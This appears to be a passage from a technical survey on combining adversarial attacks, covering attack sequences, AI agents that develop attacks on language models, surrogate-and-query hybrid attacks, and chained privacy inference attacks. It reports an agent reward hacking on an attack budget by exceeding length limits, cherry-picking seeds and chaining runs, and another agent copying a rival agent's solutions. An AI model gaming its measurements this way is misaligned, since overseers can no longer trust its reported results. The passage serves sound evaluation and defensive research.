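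The sequence did slightly better than AutoAttack with about a sixth of the gradient computations. It also gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on the six other CIFAR-10 defenses in the comparison, by 0.08 to 0.68 points. Mao and colleagues also kept the results from intermediate stages and used whichever worked, so the attack is partly a best-of combination, and its 0.4-point lead over the ensemble isn't purely a benefit of sequencing.

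The count of 800 gradients leaves out the search, which took three GPU-days (one graphics processor running for three days). The search does not weaken the result as a test of a white-box defense, but the sequence takes a sixth of AutoAttack's computation only for evaluators who reuse it. Mao and colleagues found the sequence by attacking one model and then reused it on the others. Searching again for each defense lowered robust accuracy by only about another 0.1 points on average.

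They also ran a version with no limit on the total change, using 19 attacks that included fog, other image corruptions and spatial shifts. Two defenses' accuracy fell from nearly 100% against the individual attacks to around zero against a sequence of them. Without that limit, a sequence counts as a successful attack only if people would still recognize the bird or bicycle in the changed image, for example after two rounds of fog and a layer of noise.

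### Agents that write new attacks

Both of these methods choose from a fixed set of parts. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code by itself, can also change the parts. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of 33 earlier attacks on language models, along with their results, and told them to develop better ones. In each round, an agent read the existing code and results, wrote a new attack, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next.

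In their main task, an attack must find a 15-token input that makes a language model produce a random, harmless sequence of ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because a random sequence has no meaning to exploit, the task mostly measures how well the attack searches. Every attack had white-box access and 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Panfilov and colleagues scored attacks by their loss, which falls as the model assigns the target sequence a higher probability. The agents worked on one set of targets, and the researchers then tested the attacks on targets that the agents could not see.

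For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues used an automatic program to tune the numerical settings of 25 earlier attacks, with 100 trials per attack. The agents had 100 experiments. The table gives results for one target model, Qwen-2.5-7B, using each agent's version with the lowest training loss.

| Source of the attack | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
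| Earlier attack, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

The merged attacks from Claude and Kimi had about a tenth of the tuned attack's test loss. The test loss of GPT-5.5's attack was only 0.35 lower than the tuned attack's, and both losses had standard deviations above 1, so its lead was much less certain. GLM's attack did better than the untuned attack but worse than the tuned one.

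On other models, the advantage was smaller and less consistent, and again no attack was best on every model. Averaged over five target models, Claude's attack had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned attack. The tuning program had worked only on Qwen-2.5-7B, while Claude had worked on three of the five models, which probably helped it. Yet on Llama-2-7B, one of those three, Claude's attack had a loss of 4.49, worse than the best tuned attack's 3.05. On Gemma-2-2B, an untuned attack from 2024 had a loss of 0.27, compared with 1.41 for Claude's.

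Panfilov and colleagues had also removed parts of the earlier attacks that serve only to get past safety training, such as a second model that judges whether an answer is harmful. This makes the comparison of search methods fair, but they acknowledge that an attack that relied on those parts could rank low in it and still work well for its original purpose.

The limit of 10¹⁷ FLOPs applies to one run of a finished attack and excludes the resources used to develop it. With GPT-5.5, an experiment took about 19 minutes on average, so 100 experiments took roughly 32 hours on five GPUs. The agent also processed 260 million tokens. The loss table does not include these resources or the compute used for the 2,500 tuning trials. Like the three GPU-days in Mao and colleagues' search, both matter mainly for estimating the resources an attacker would need.

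### How much came from recombination

Most of the improvement came from merging earlier attacks and tuning the combinations. Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm. Claude's and Kimi's best versions came from separate runs, but two of the leading attacks from those runs combined the same two published methods and differed mainly in three numerical settings. Claude added some new mechanisms for escaping dead ends in the search, but the versions that used them did not set the record.

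Merging methods did not reliably help. One of Claude's early merges of two published methods had a training loss of 8.66, more than twice that of the untuned attack in the table. Claude succeeded by trying many combinations, dropping the bad ones and running dozens of experiments on the best.

A further experiment measured how much the library helped by starting Claude from a single earlier attack instead of 33. Its best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, which was worse than the tuning program's 1.70.

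The agent without the library still had access to published ideas from its training and online. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of having working code and past results, and probably understates how much the agents depended on earlier research. Each condition was run only once, so luck may also have affected the result.

Keeping the conditions separate was difficult. In another run without the library, the GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers caught this by watching the run, then stopped it and restarted it from an earlier point. Testing on held-out targets would not have revealed the problem, because a copied attack works just as well on new targets.

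### How one agent broke its budget

The clearest breaches came in a separate run, in which Claude developed attacks on a safety classifier. After about 95 versions, it stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the way the researchers measured success. This is reward hacking, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) defines as obtaining reward by subverting the measurement instead of accomplishing the task. The paper tests how well monitors detect it.

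The agent made some inputs longer than the permitted change allowed. It also searched for random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) that happened to give good results, and it started new runs from the solutions of earlier ones. The best version before these changes had a training loss of 1.19. Searching over seeds lowered it to 0.60, and chaining runs lowered it to 0.03. None of these changes improved results on held-out cases.

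Many attacks normally try several seeds. PGD, for example, often uses random restarts, which an evaluator can count. The problem arises when an attack tries many seeds but only one is counted. Suppose an attack's loss varies across seeds with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 50 will be about 0.9 on average, although the attack itself has not improved. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that try many seeds in private and share only the best result. It also notes that the size of this effect depends on the total number of attempts, so spreading them over many rounds need not reduce it.

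Starting from an earlier solution is also legitimate if the evaluator counts the computation that produced it. In Mao and colleagues' sequences, each attack starts from the previous one's solution, and the gradient count includes every stage. In the Claudini run, each link in the chain had its own budget of 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so ten linked runs could use 10¹⁶ while each appeared to stay within the limit. Under the preservation test, the earlier solution counts as part of the attack's computation, not as data the attacker held beforehand.

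The held-out evaluation exposed these breaches because a lucky seed or an old solution fits only the case the agent trained on. Such an evaluation works only if the agent cannot access the held-out cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* lists training on held-out data among the observed hacks, and some agents in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* inferred held-out labels by comparing the scores of different submissions.

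The instructions that Panfilov and colleagues released for their agents forbid an attack from changing the input length, the compute budget or the target model. A benchmark can also enforce some limits itself by rejecting any input over the length limit, choosing the seeds and deleting saved solutions between runs. This would stop all three breaches before they affected the training loss, so researchers wouldn't have to find them afterward.

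### A shortcut that passed the held-out test

Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a different way to lower the loss on the random-target task. The input was longer than the target, so the attack could start from an input that already included the target. The version that used this shortcut had a training loss of 0.09 and a test loss of 0.04, both lower than any other agent's. Panfilov and colleagues considered the shortcut valid but unintended. They told the agent not to pursue it and left it out of the main comparison, which is why the table above shows a weaker GPT-5.5 attack.

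The shortcut preserves the threat model because it exceeds none of the five entries. The attacker knows the target sequence by definition, and the input length, access and computation all stay within the limits. However, random targets were used so that a low loss would indicate a better search method, and the shortcut undermines that inference.

Held-out targets could not expose the shortcut because it works for any target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* reports the same difficulty with other agents, whose solutions relied on patterns in both the training and held-out data. The researchers recognized the attack's shortcut by looking at what the attack did, then confirmed on a different task that it was not a general improvement. On models trained to resist attacks, the best merged attacks still beat the tuned ones, but the version with the shortcut did worse than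 the tuned attacks.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses a similar check on code meant to speed up model training. If the code is more than 2% faster in an isolated benchmark but keeps less than half of that gain in real training, the result counts as reward hacking. Such a rule can catch a shortcut only if the shortcut loses much of its advantage in the second setting. Held-out targets would not have caught this one, because its lead over the tuned attack grew from 1.61 on the training targets to 2.41 on the held-out ones.

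### Counting a helper model

In the work without the library, an agent also found a published method online that relies on a second model, and downloaded a model to use for this. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which uses a small model to screen candidate inputs so that the large target model evaluates only the most promising ones.

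Panfilov and colleagues estimate the computation for one pass through a model as

FLOPs = 2N × (input tokens + output tokens),

where N is roughly the number of parameters. Computing gradients adds twice as much again. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 15 input tokens and 10 output tokens, one pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, and a pass with gradients takes about 10¹². The budget of 10¹⁷ therefore allows around 95,000 passes with gradients. The formula covers a single model, and Panfilov and colleagues do not mention helpers in their account of it.

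The size of the omission depends on the helper. Suppose an attack normally evaluates 512 candidates on the 7-billion-parameter target at each step, but a helper narrows them to 60.

| Helper's size | Cost per step, counting only the target | Cost per step, counting both models |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 512 target passes | 512 target passes |
| 0.1 billion parameters | 60 | 67 |
| 1 billion parameters | 60 | 133 |

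Leaving the smaller helper out of the compute count makes little difference. Leaving out the larger one makes the attack appear 8.5 times more efficient, when it is only 3.8 times more efficient. Under a fixed compute budget that ignores the larger helper, the attack could take more than twice as many steps as it should.

Zhao and colleagues treat the helper's computation as small and report both FLOPs and running time. In one of their tests, the method used about a fifth as many FLOPs per step but ran only 3.5 times faster, so the two measures can give noticeably different estimates of the savings. The gap does not show that they undercounted the helper's computation, because running time can also include delays unrelated to the helper.

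To preserve the threat model, an evaluator should apply the formula to every model the attack runs and add up the results. The helper should also be listed under data, since the attacker must have it before the attack begins. A threat model that mentions only the target does not automatically allow a helper, even a public model that is easy to obtain. If the budget left out a helper in the run without the library, the loss of 2.12 makes that run look better than it was, and the library's real advantage was larger than reported.

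## Combining a local stand-in model with queries to the target

Helper models matter even more when the attacker does not have the target's parameters. The attacker can prepare an input on a surrogate, a local model whose parameters they do have, and then try it on the target. They can also query the target and learn from its outputs. Many attacks now do both, and their success depends heavily on the surrogate.

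### Transfer, query and hybrid attacks

An input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task, and transfer attacks rely on this. The attacker runs a white-box attack, such as PGD, on one or more surrogates and submits the result to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a strict form in which the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the input. Transfer attacks therefore need few queries, but they often fail, especially when the attacker wants the target to output a particular class.

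A query attack needs no surrogate. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) describes one example, the Square Attack, which is the random search in AutoAttack. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colors up or down by ε. The attacker then changes a randomly placed square in the same way, queries the target, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to an error. The attack usually succeeds if the attacker can repeat this step thousands of times.

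Hybrid attacks use both surrogates and queries. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, divides hybrids into those where the surrogate helps the query attack and those where queries improve the surrogate. Both types are supply combinations.

A surrogate can provide a better starting point. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested this with a label-only attack that randomly flips the signs of some of the changes to an image. Starting from a pattern prepared on a surrogate reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12 queries.

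A surrogate can also narrow the search. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a label-only attack called Prior-OPT. The attacker picks a direction from the original image, measures how far the image must move that way before the label changes, and then adjusts the direction to shorten the distance. The best adjustment follows a gradient that the attacker can't compute and must estimate by testing other directions. An earlier attack, Sign-OPT, tests random directions, and Prior-OPT adds the gradient computed on a surrogate.

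Ma and colleagues measure the quality of an estimate by its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a perpendicular one. For an image with d values and q directions, the expected square of this similarity is

Sign-OPT: (1/d) × (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

Prior-OPT with one surrogate: α² + ((1 − α²)/(d − 1)) × (2(q − 2)/π + 1),

where α is the similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 50 directions, Sign-OPT's typical similarity is about 0.10. A surrogate with α = 0.3 raises it to about 0.32. If the surrogate's gradient is useless (α = 0), the similarity stays at about 0.10, so in theory a bad surrogate does little harm.

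In the other type of hybrid, the target's outputs improve the surrogate. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes BASES, an attack that prepares inputs on several surrogates at once and uses the target's feedback to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes attacks that train a generator of altered images on surrogates and then update it with queries. An attacker may also obtain a surrogate by stealing the target model through queries.

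### Four axes for classifying black-box attacks

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker has at the outset.

| Axis | Categories, from least to most |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | Not allowed; allowed |
| Detail of the target's feedback | Label only; top-k scores; scores for all classes |
| Quality of auxiliary data | No overlap with the target's training distribution; partial overlap; complete overlap |
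| Quantity of auxiliary data | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

Feedback matters only when the attacker can make queries, so the axes give 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. These include every setting where the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which they consider perhaps the most realistic case. Only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for top-k scores, although many commercial services return them.

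The axes cover two of the five threat-model entries, access and data, and split each into two parts. They leave out the goal, the permitted change and the cost, so attacks in the same category can still have different threat models.

### Knowledge hidden in a downloaded model

Many attackers download a pretrained surrogate instead of training one. Even if they hold no images, they benefit from the data used to train the surrogate. If the target's developer used the same data, the two models probably share many weaknesses. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attacker as having no initial data, but judge data quality by the surrogate's training set. An attacker who uses ImageNet surrogates against an ImageNet classifier has complete overlap in training data, even if the paper describes the target as unknown.

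Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that using surrogates that share training data with the target breaks the black-box assumption. They list 18 earlier attacks, nearly all of which were evaluated this way. To measure the effect, they collected about two million images from the web, trained surrogates on some of them, and attacked ImageNet models. They then repeated the attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost.

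| Surrogates | Trained on web images | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGG models | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 61.0 | 71.9 |

The first column gives each group's best result, which came from surrogates with 14 or about 25 classes. The ImageNet surrogates had 1,000 classes, so shared data may not explain the whole difference. The web surrogates also benefited from ImageNet, because Jalwana and colleagues used its class names to find the images. Even so, the attack kept most of its effectiveness without the target's training images.

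Tashiro and colleagues (2020) found something similar for a hybrid attack in *Diversity can be Transferred*. Their method, output diversified sampling (ODS), picks search directions that change a surrogate's outputs in varied ways. They added it to a label-only attack and measured the median ℓ2 change needed after 10,000 queries. It was 4.30 without surrogates, 0.57 with ordinary ImageNet surrogates, and 0.98 with surrogates trained on 100 classes that did not appear in the test. However, the target was a standard ImageNet model that had also learned those 100 classes, so the experiment did not test surrogates trained on data unrelated to the target's.

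Shared datasets remain common. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), for example, trains its surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the same datasets it uses to test the targets. This is reasonable if the threat model grants the attacker that data. If the original threat model allowed the attacker only to alter the image, the extra knowledge violates it, and a paper that doesn't mention this knowledge leaves the violation undisclosed.

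### A simple baseline that beat a published hybrid

Surrogates can also make comparisons between attacks unfair. Tashiro and colleagues combined ODS with random gradient-free estimation (RGF), which estimates a gradient from the target's scores. They gave the resulting attack, ODS-RGF, four surrogates and compared it with the Square Attack, which had none. They concluded that attacks with ODS outperformed the state of the art in various settings.

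Suya and colleagues combined the Square Attack with the same four surrogates in an attack called Hybrid-Square. It first uses the surrogates to prepare a candidate adversarial example for each image and tries it on the target. It then runs the Square Attack only on the images whose candidates fail. For their test, they followed Tashiro and colleagues' setup, in which the attacker tries to make a ResNet-50 classifier output a chosen class for 300 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

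| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF had appeared to halve the number of queries, but a much simpler method with the same surrogates needed less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF and succeeded on every image. Most of the savings probably came from images whose candidates transferred, since these needed no search. If the Square Attack still took 2,317 queries on each remaining image, an overall average of 117 would mean that about 95% of the candidates transferred.

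This overturned the claim that ODS-RGF was the state of the art for targeted ℓ∞ attacks with surrogates. The experiment did not cover ℓ2 attacks, where Tashiro and colleagues had reported their clearest gains, including a drop from 11,647 queries to 1,285 for targeted attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, they described ODS-RGF only as comparable to the Square Attack. They also compared it with another hybrid, P-RGF, giving each method one surrogate. ODS-RGF performed better, with a 92.0% success rate for targeted ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 65.3% for P-RGF.

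Evaluators should therefore compare a new hybrid with older attacks that have the same surrogates, even if this means adapting the older attacks to use them. Otherwise, they cannot tell how much of any improvement comes from a better algorithm and how much from having surrogates.

### Newer hybrids and the choice of surrogate

Ma and colleagues report that Prior-OPT significantly outperforms 11 other attacks, but only two of those, BBA and SQBA, use a surrogate. The table shows the average ℓ2 change each attack needed to fool a vision transformer (ViT) after 10,000 queries. Smaller is better.

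| Attack | Surrogates | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 4.57 |
| SQBA | ResNet-50 | 5.20 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 | 5.20 |
| SQBA | ConViT | 4.45 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 3.61 |

With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, Prior-OPT tied with SQBA, and both did worse than Sign-OPT. ResNet-50's architecture is very different from the target's, so its gradients may have been of little help, and Prior-OPT uses extra queries to measure how useful they are. Adding ConViT, which is a transformer like the target, gave Prior-OPT the best result in the table, but SQBA used only one surrogate. Against a different target, Inception-v4, Prior-OPT clearly did better with equal resources, needing a change of 4.03 compared with 7.42 for SQBA with the same surrogate.

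The best surrogate also depends on the target's training. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested two hybrids, BASES and TREMBA, with undefended surrogates. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the hybrids succeeded on 81.1% and 89.6% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they succeeded on only 2.8% and 3.6%, while the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, reached 16.1%. The attacks may not have had equal query budgets, but quadrupling the hybrids' query budget still left them far weaker against the defended model than against the undefended one.

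Djilani and colleagues then gave BASES robust surrogates. Its success rate against Swin-L, one of the best-defended models, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above the Square Attack's 8.7%. But one of the new surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller model with the same type of architecture and the same defense. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the robust surrogates lowered BASES's success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker therefore has to know or guess whether the target is defended, and an evaluator who picks the best surrogate for each target assumes the attacker has that knowledge.

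Some recent evaluations make it easier to see what the surrogates contribute. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) studies transfer attacks on chatbots that accept images. It lists the surrogates for each attack and uses the same three for its own method and two of its rivals. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reruns one attack, M-Attack-V2, with different sets of surrogates. With a set that included a vision-language model, the attack succeeded 73% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 75% against GPT-6.1 Sol. With a rival attack's surrogates, the rates were 74% and 62%. Changing only the surrogates shifted the GPT-6.1 Sol result by 13 points, which could easily be mistaken for a difference between attack methods.

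### Why more feedback did not produce a better attack

Giving every attack the same resources does not make a comparison fair if it omits attacks that need fewer. Suya and colleagues showed this for targeted attacks in which the target model returns only its top label and that label's score. They adapted the Square Attack to this setting by starting from an image of the target class, as the top-k attack by Ilyas and colleagues does.

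With a limit of 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat the earlier one as the number of queries grew. By the usual standard, this made it the new state of the art for top-k feedback. But SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label and ignores the score, beat it at most query counts.

Label-only attacks also work in the top-k setting, so they belong in the comparison. Scores are still useful, however. At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that saw scores for all classes succeeded almost every time. A good top-k attack should have a success rate between these two, but researchers have not yet learned to make full use of a single score.

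### Counting time instead of iterations

Evaluators often give transfer attacks the same number of iterations (optimization steps on the surrogate). Suya and colleagues consider this unfair because some attacks take much longer per step. An attacker with a deadline wants the highest success rate in the time available.

They compared 11 transfer attacks, first over 100 iterations and then over 30 minutes for each batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM over equal iterations, but it ran almost twice as fast and did better over equal time. Its success rate rose from below 20% after the usual 40 iterations to nearly 80% when it ran for longer.

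Which query attack is better can depend on whether queries or running time are limited. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks, BayesOpt and RayS. BayesOpt did better with few queries, but it needs heavy local computation to choose each one, and RayS had a much higher success rate for the same running time. An attacker who fears detection might prefer BayesOpt, while one with unlimited queries would choose RayS.

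Running time is hard to compare across papers because it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on the same machine to keep their timings consistent. Running time is still worth reporting alongside the number of queries, particularly for attacks with many surrogates. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports it for an attack that draws on four surrogates but uses only some of them at each step. Using two at a time instead of all four reduced the running time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and memory from 18.4 to 11.2 gigabytes, while the average success rate fell only from 45.2% to 44.4%. Standard settings for transfer benchmarks can make such comparisons easier.

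An attacker can't reliably use performance on the surrogates to decide when to stop a run. In Suya and colleagues' tests, attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target often kept rising long afterward. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten iterations, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving.

An evaluator can find the best stopping point by testing the target after every iteration, but an attacker without query access cannot. Reporting the peak result as a transfer attack would therefore violate the threat model without disclosing it. *ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks deepfake detectors, avoids this by testing the target only once, after choosing the final image. It notes that earlier work with AI agents let the target's scores influence which candidates were chosen. That feedback turns a transfer attack into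 a hybrid, and the evaluator should count those tests as queries.

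## Using one inference attack to strengthen another

Attackers can also combine attacks to learn more about a model's training data. Liu and colleagues studied such combinations for models already in use, excluding model stealing and attacks on training. In each of their four combinations, a supporting attack gives the main attack information it would otherwise lack, so all four are supply combinations.

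### Three stages and four combinations

Liu and colleagues classify a combination by when the main attack uses the extra information. At the preparation stage, it helps the attacker build a dataset or train a model before the main attack begins. At the execution stage, the main attack uses it alongside the target's outputs. At the evaluation stage, it corrects a result the main attack has already produced.

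| Supporting attack | Main attack | Stage | What the main attack receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Attribute inference | Preparation | The estimated share of training records with the attribute |
| Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Execution | The distance from each record to an adversarial example |
| Adversarial examples | Property inference | Execution | The same kind of distance for each image in a test set |
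| Property inference | Membership inference | Evaluation | The estimated share of training records that resemble the record in some property |

In attribute inference, the attacker trains a small classifier to recognize an attribute from the target's internal representation of an image. If the attribute was rare in the target's training data, this classifier may favor one answer. To counter this, the attacker uses property inference to estimate the attribute's share p, then samples their own data at a ratio of c(1 − p), where c is the property attack's confidence. With p = 0.2 and c = 0.95, the ratio is 0.76, so the attacker collects more images with the attribute that was rare in the target's training data.

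Adversarial examples help with membership inference because a model's labels tend to be harder to change for training records. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, built an attack on this alone, in which the attacker alters a record until its label changes and takes a large alteration as a sign of membership. Liu and colleagues instead add the ℓ2 size of the alteration to the main attack's usual inputs, such as the target model's scores. They find the altered image with PGD for a white-box attacker and with the Square Attack for a black-box one.

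The distances work similarly in property inference. The attacker trains shadow models on datasets with different proportions of a group, such as 50% or 20% men, and then trains a classifier to recognize the proportion from a model's outputs. Liu and colleagues also give this classifier the distances.

At the evaluation stage, the attacker adds a correction to each record's membership score:

correction = λ(P − 0.5),

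where P is the estimated share of training records with the same property as this one, and a small network chooses λ. If 80% of the training images show animals, the score of an animal picture rises by 0.3λ and the score of any other picture falls by 0.3λ. If the mix is even, the correction is zero, so it can help only when the training data are unbalanced.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the combinations on three architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19) and three image datasets (CIFAR10, the celebrity faces in CelebA, and a version of Places with 20 kinds of scene). They stopped training each target model once its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. They released their code as CoAT, a toolkit with separate modules for preparing data and models, running attacks, combining them and analyzing the results. Users can replace any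 attack or add new combinations.

The table gives accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR10. Guessing would score about 50% in every row.

| Main attack | Supporting attack | Main attack alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Property inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference | Adversarial examples | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Property inference | Adversarial examples | 89.0% | 96.0% |
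| Membership inference | Property inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

The combined attack improves property inference modestly but consistently. Each figure comes from 100 target models, so the combined attack inferred the property correctly for seven more of them. A gain of that size could be luck in a single test, but accuracy rose in all nine pairings of dataset and architecture, by 2 to 13 points. Liu and colleagues estimate that the distances improved the ResNet18 result as much as training at least 300 more shadow models would have.

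The results also depend on which property the attacker infers. On CIFAR10, the property is the share of animals, which follows directly from the mix of classes the model learned. On CelebA, it is arched eyebrows, which the target was not trained to recognize. The property attack alone scored only 51% to 54% on CelebA, while the combination scored 60% to 63%.

### Baselines that had already failed

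The largest gain in the table, for attribute inference, is also the least informative, because in three of the nine pairings the original attack was almost certainly giving every image the same answer. It scored exactly 50.0% in those three, which Liu and colleagues describe as random guessing, but its F1 score was 0.667 each time. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the attack finds). Random guessing on a balanced test gives an F1 score of about 0.5, whereas answering "yes" to every image gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 score of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667.

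An attacker would notice this on their own labeled images and could rebalance the data or retrain the classifier without any property inference. In the three pairings where the original attack collapsed, the combination gained 39 to 42 points. In the other six, it gained 1.6 to 8.3 points, averaging 4.1.

On two of the datasets, an attacker could also infer the attribute from the target's predicted class alone. The attribute is whether the picture shows an animal on CIFAR10, and whether the scene is indoors on Places. A picture classified as a frog, for example, shows an animal. A ResNet18 trained on an even mix identified the exact class of 67.7% of CIFAR10 test images, so an attacker who read off the class would get at least that many attributes right. The true figure is probably much higher, because mistaking a cat for a dog would still give the right attribute. Only CelebA tests whether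 the combination can reveal something that the predicted class does not, and the combination's gains there were 3.6 to 8.3 points.

Liu and colleagues also chained three attacks, using adversarial examples to improve property inference and property inference to improve attribute inference. Compared with using only property inference to support attribute inference, the chain raised accuracy in six pairings and lowered it in three, for an average gain of 0.4 points. A chain ending in membership inference did little better. For VGG19 on Places, accuracy was 63.0% for the original attack, 64.7% with property inference and 65.2% with the full chain.

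The results for the attribute chain list different baselines from the results for the two-attack combination. The original attack is nominally the same in both, and five of the nine baselines match exactly. These are the other four:

| Target | Original attack, two-attack results | Original attack, chain results | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CelebA | 73.6% | 50.0% | 78.2% |
| VGG19, CelebA | 66.4% | 50.0% | 76.1% |
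| VGG19, CIFAR10 | 90.5% | 50.0% | 93.8% |
| VGG19, Places | 91.0% | 50.0% | 91.9% |

For VGG19 on CIFAR10, the chain's gain is either 43.8 points or 3.3. Liu and colleagues may have rerun the original attack and got much lower scores in these four cases, or one of the tables may contain the wrong numbers. If the attack can score 90.5% in one run and 50.0% in the next, a comparison needs several runs of each version.

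Baseline results for membership inference also vary. LiRA uses shadow models to estimate how likely the target's output would be if a record were in the training data and if it were not. Against ResNet18 on CIFAR10, at a false positive rate of 0.1% (one non-member in a thousand wrongly called a member), LiRA alone found 12.0% of members in one set of results and 0.2% in another. The targets may have been trained on different mixes, but that would hardly explain a sixtyfold difference.

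A corrected version could settle these questions, but none appears among Liu's publications on the website of CISPA, the German research center where Liu is listed as a PhD student. Until one appears, the lower estimates of the gains in attribute inference are safer to use.

### How much can a distance add?

The gain in membership inference needs a different explanation, because the original attack was not at chance. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), there is a theoretical reason to expect little from adding distances to scores. For a logistic regression model with weights w and bias b, the score and the signed distance to the decision boundary are

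score = σ(w·x + b) and distance = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖₂,

where σ is a fixed increasing function. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate either from the other. Even without the weights, the two rank records in the same order, so the distance adds nothing for a simple threshold attack.

Neural networks are not linear, but scores and distances performed almost identically in the experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an attack using scores was 88.1% accurate and one using distances was 88.0% accurate. Adding tests with slightly shifted copies of each image raised the distance attack's accuracy to 89.2%. They did not combine scores with distances, so their results do not rule out a larger gain, but they make a gain of 18.7 points surprising.

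They also recommend comparing every membership attack with the gap attack, which calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

The ResNet18 trained on an even mix of CIFAR10 images had a training accuracy of 89.6% and a test accuracy of 67.7%, so the gap attack would score 61.0% with a single query and no shadow models. The original attack scored 66.4%, only somewhat better. On Places, a white-box attack on ResNet18 scored 54.4% alone and 74.3% with distances. The other two architectures' accuracies on Places imply a gap attack score of about 60%, and ResNet18's is probably similar. If so, the original attack did worse than the simplest method available, and part of the 20-point gain only made up for that shortfall.

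The results are stranger at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With distances, the white-box attacks found 87% to 90% of members on CIFAR-10 and 49% to 50% on Places for all three architectures, compared with less than 2% without distances. By contrast, in *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) found that attacks based on distance alone are weak at low false positive rates, because many non-members also lie far from the boundary. When they used such an attack to pick the 4.4% of CIFAR-10 records that looked most like members, 39% of those records were non-members.

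The comparison is imperfect, since Liu and colleagues' white-box attacks also use the target's loss and gradients. Still, such similar detection rates across architectures might come from a difference between the two sets of images, or from how the distances were computed, rather than memorization. An evaluator could check by computing the same distances on a model trained on neither set. If they still separated "members" from "non-members", the attack would be detecting something other than membership.

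The black-box version has another difficulty, because *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) keeps the altered image at the edge of the perturbation budget at every step. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR10 image, the ℓ2 size of the change is therefore close to 1.74 whether the decision boundary is near or far, unless some pixels reach pure black or white. The size is informative mainly when it is zero, which means the image was misclassified before any change, and the gap attack already uses that signal. The number of queries the search needed might be a better measure of how robust the model's prediction is.

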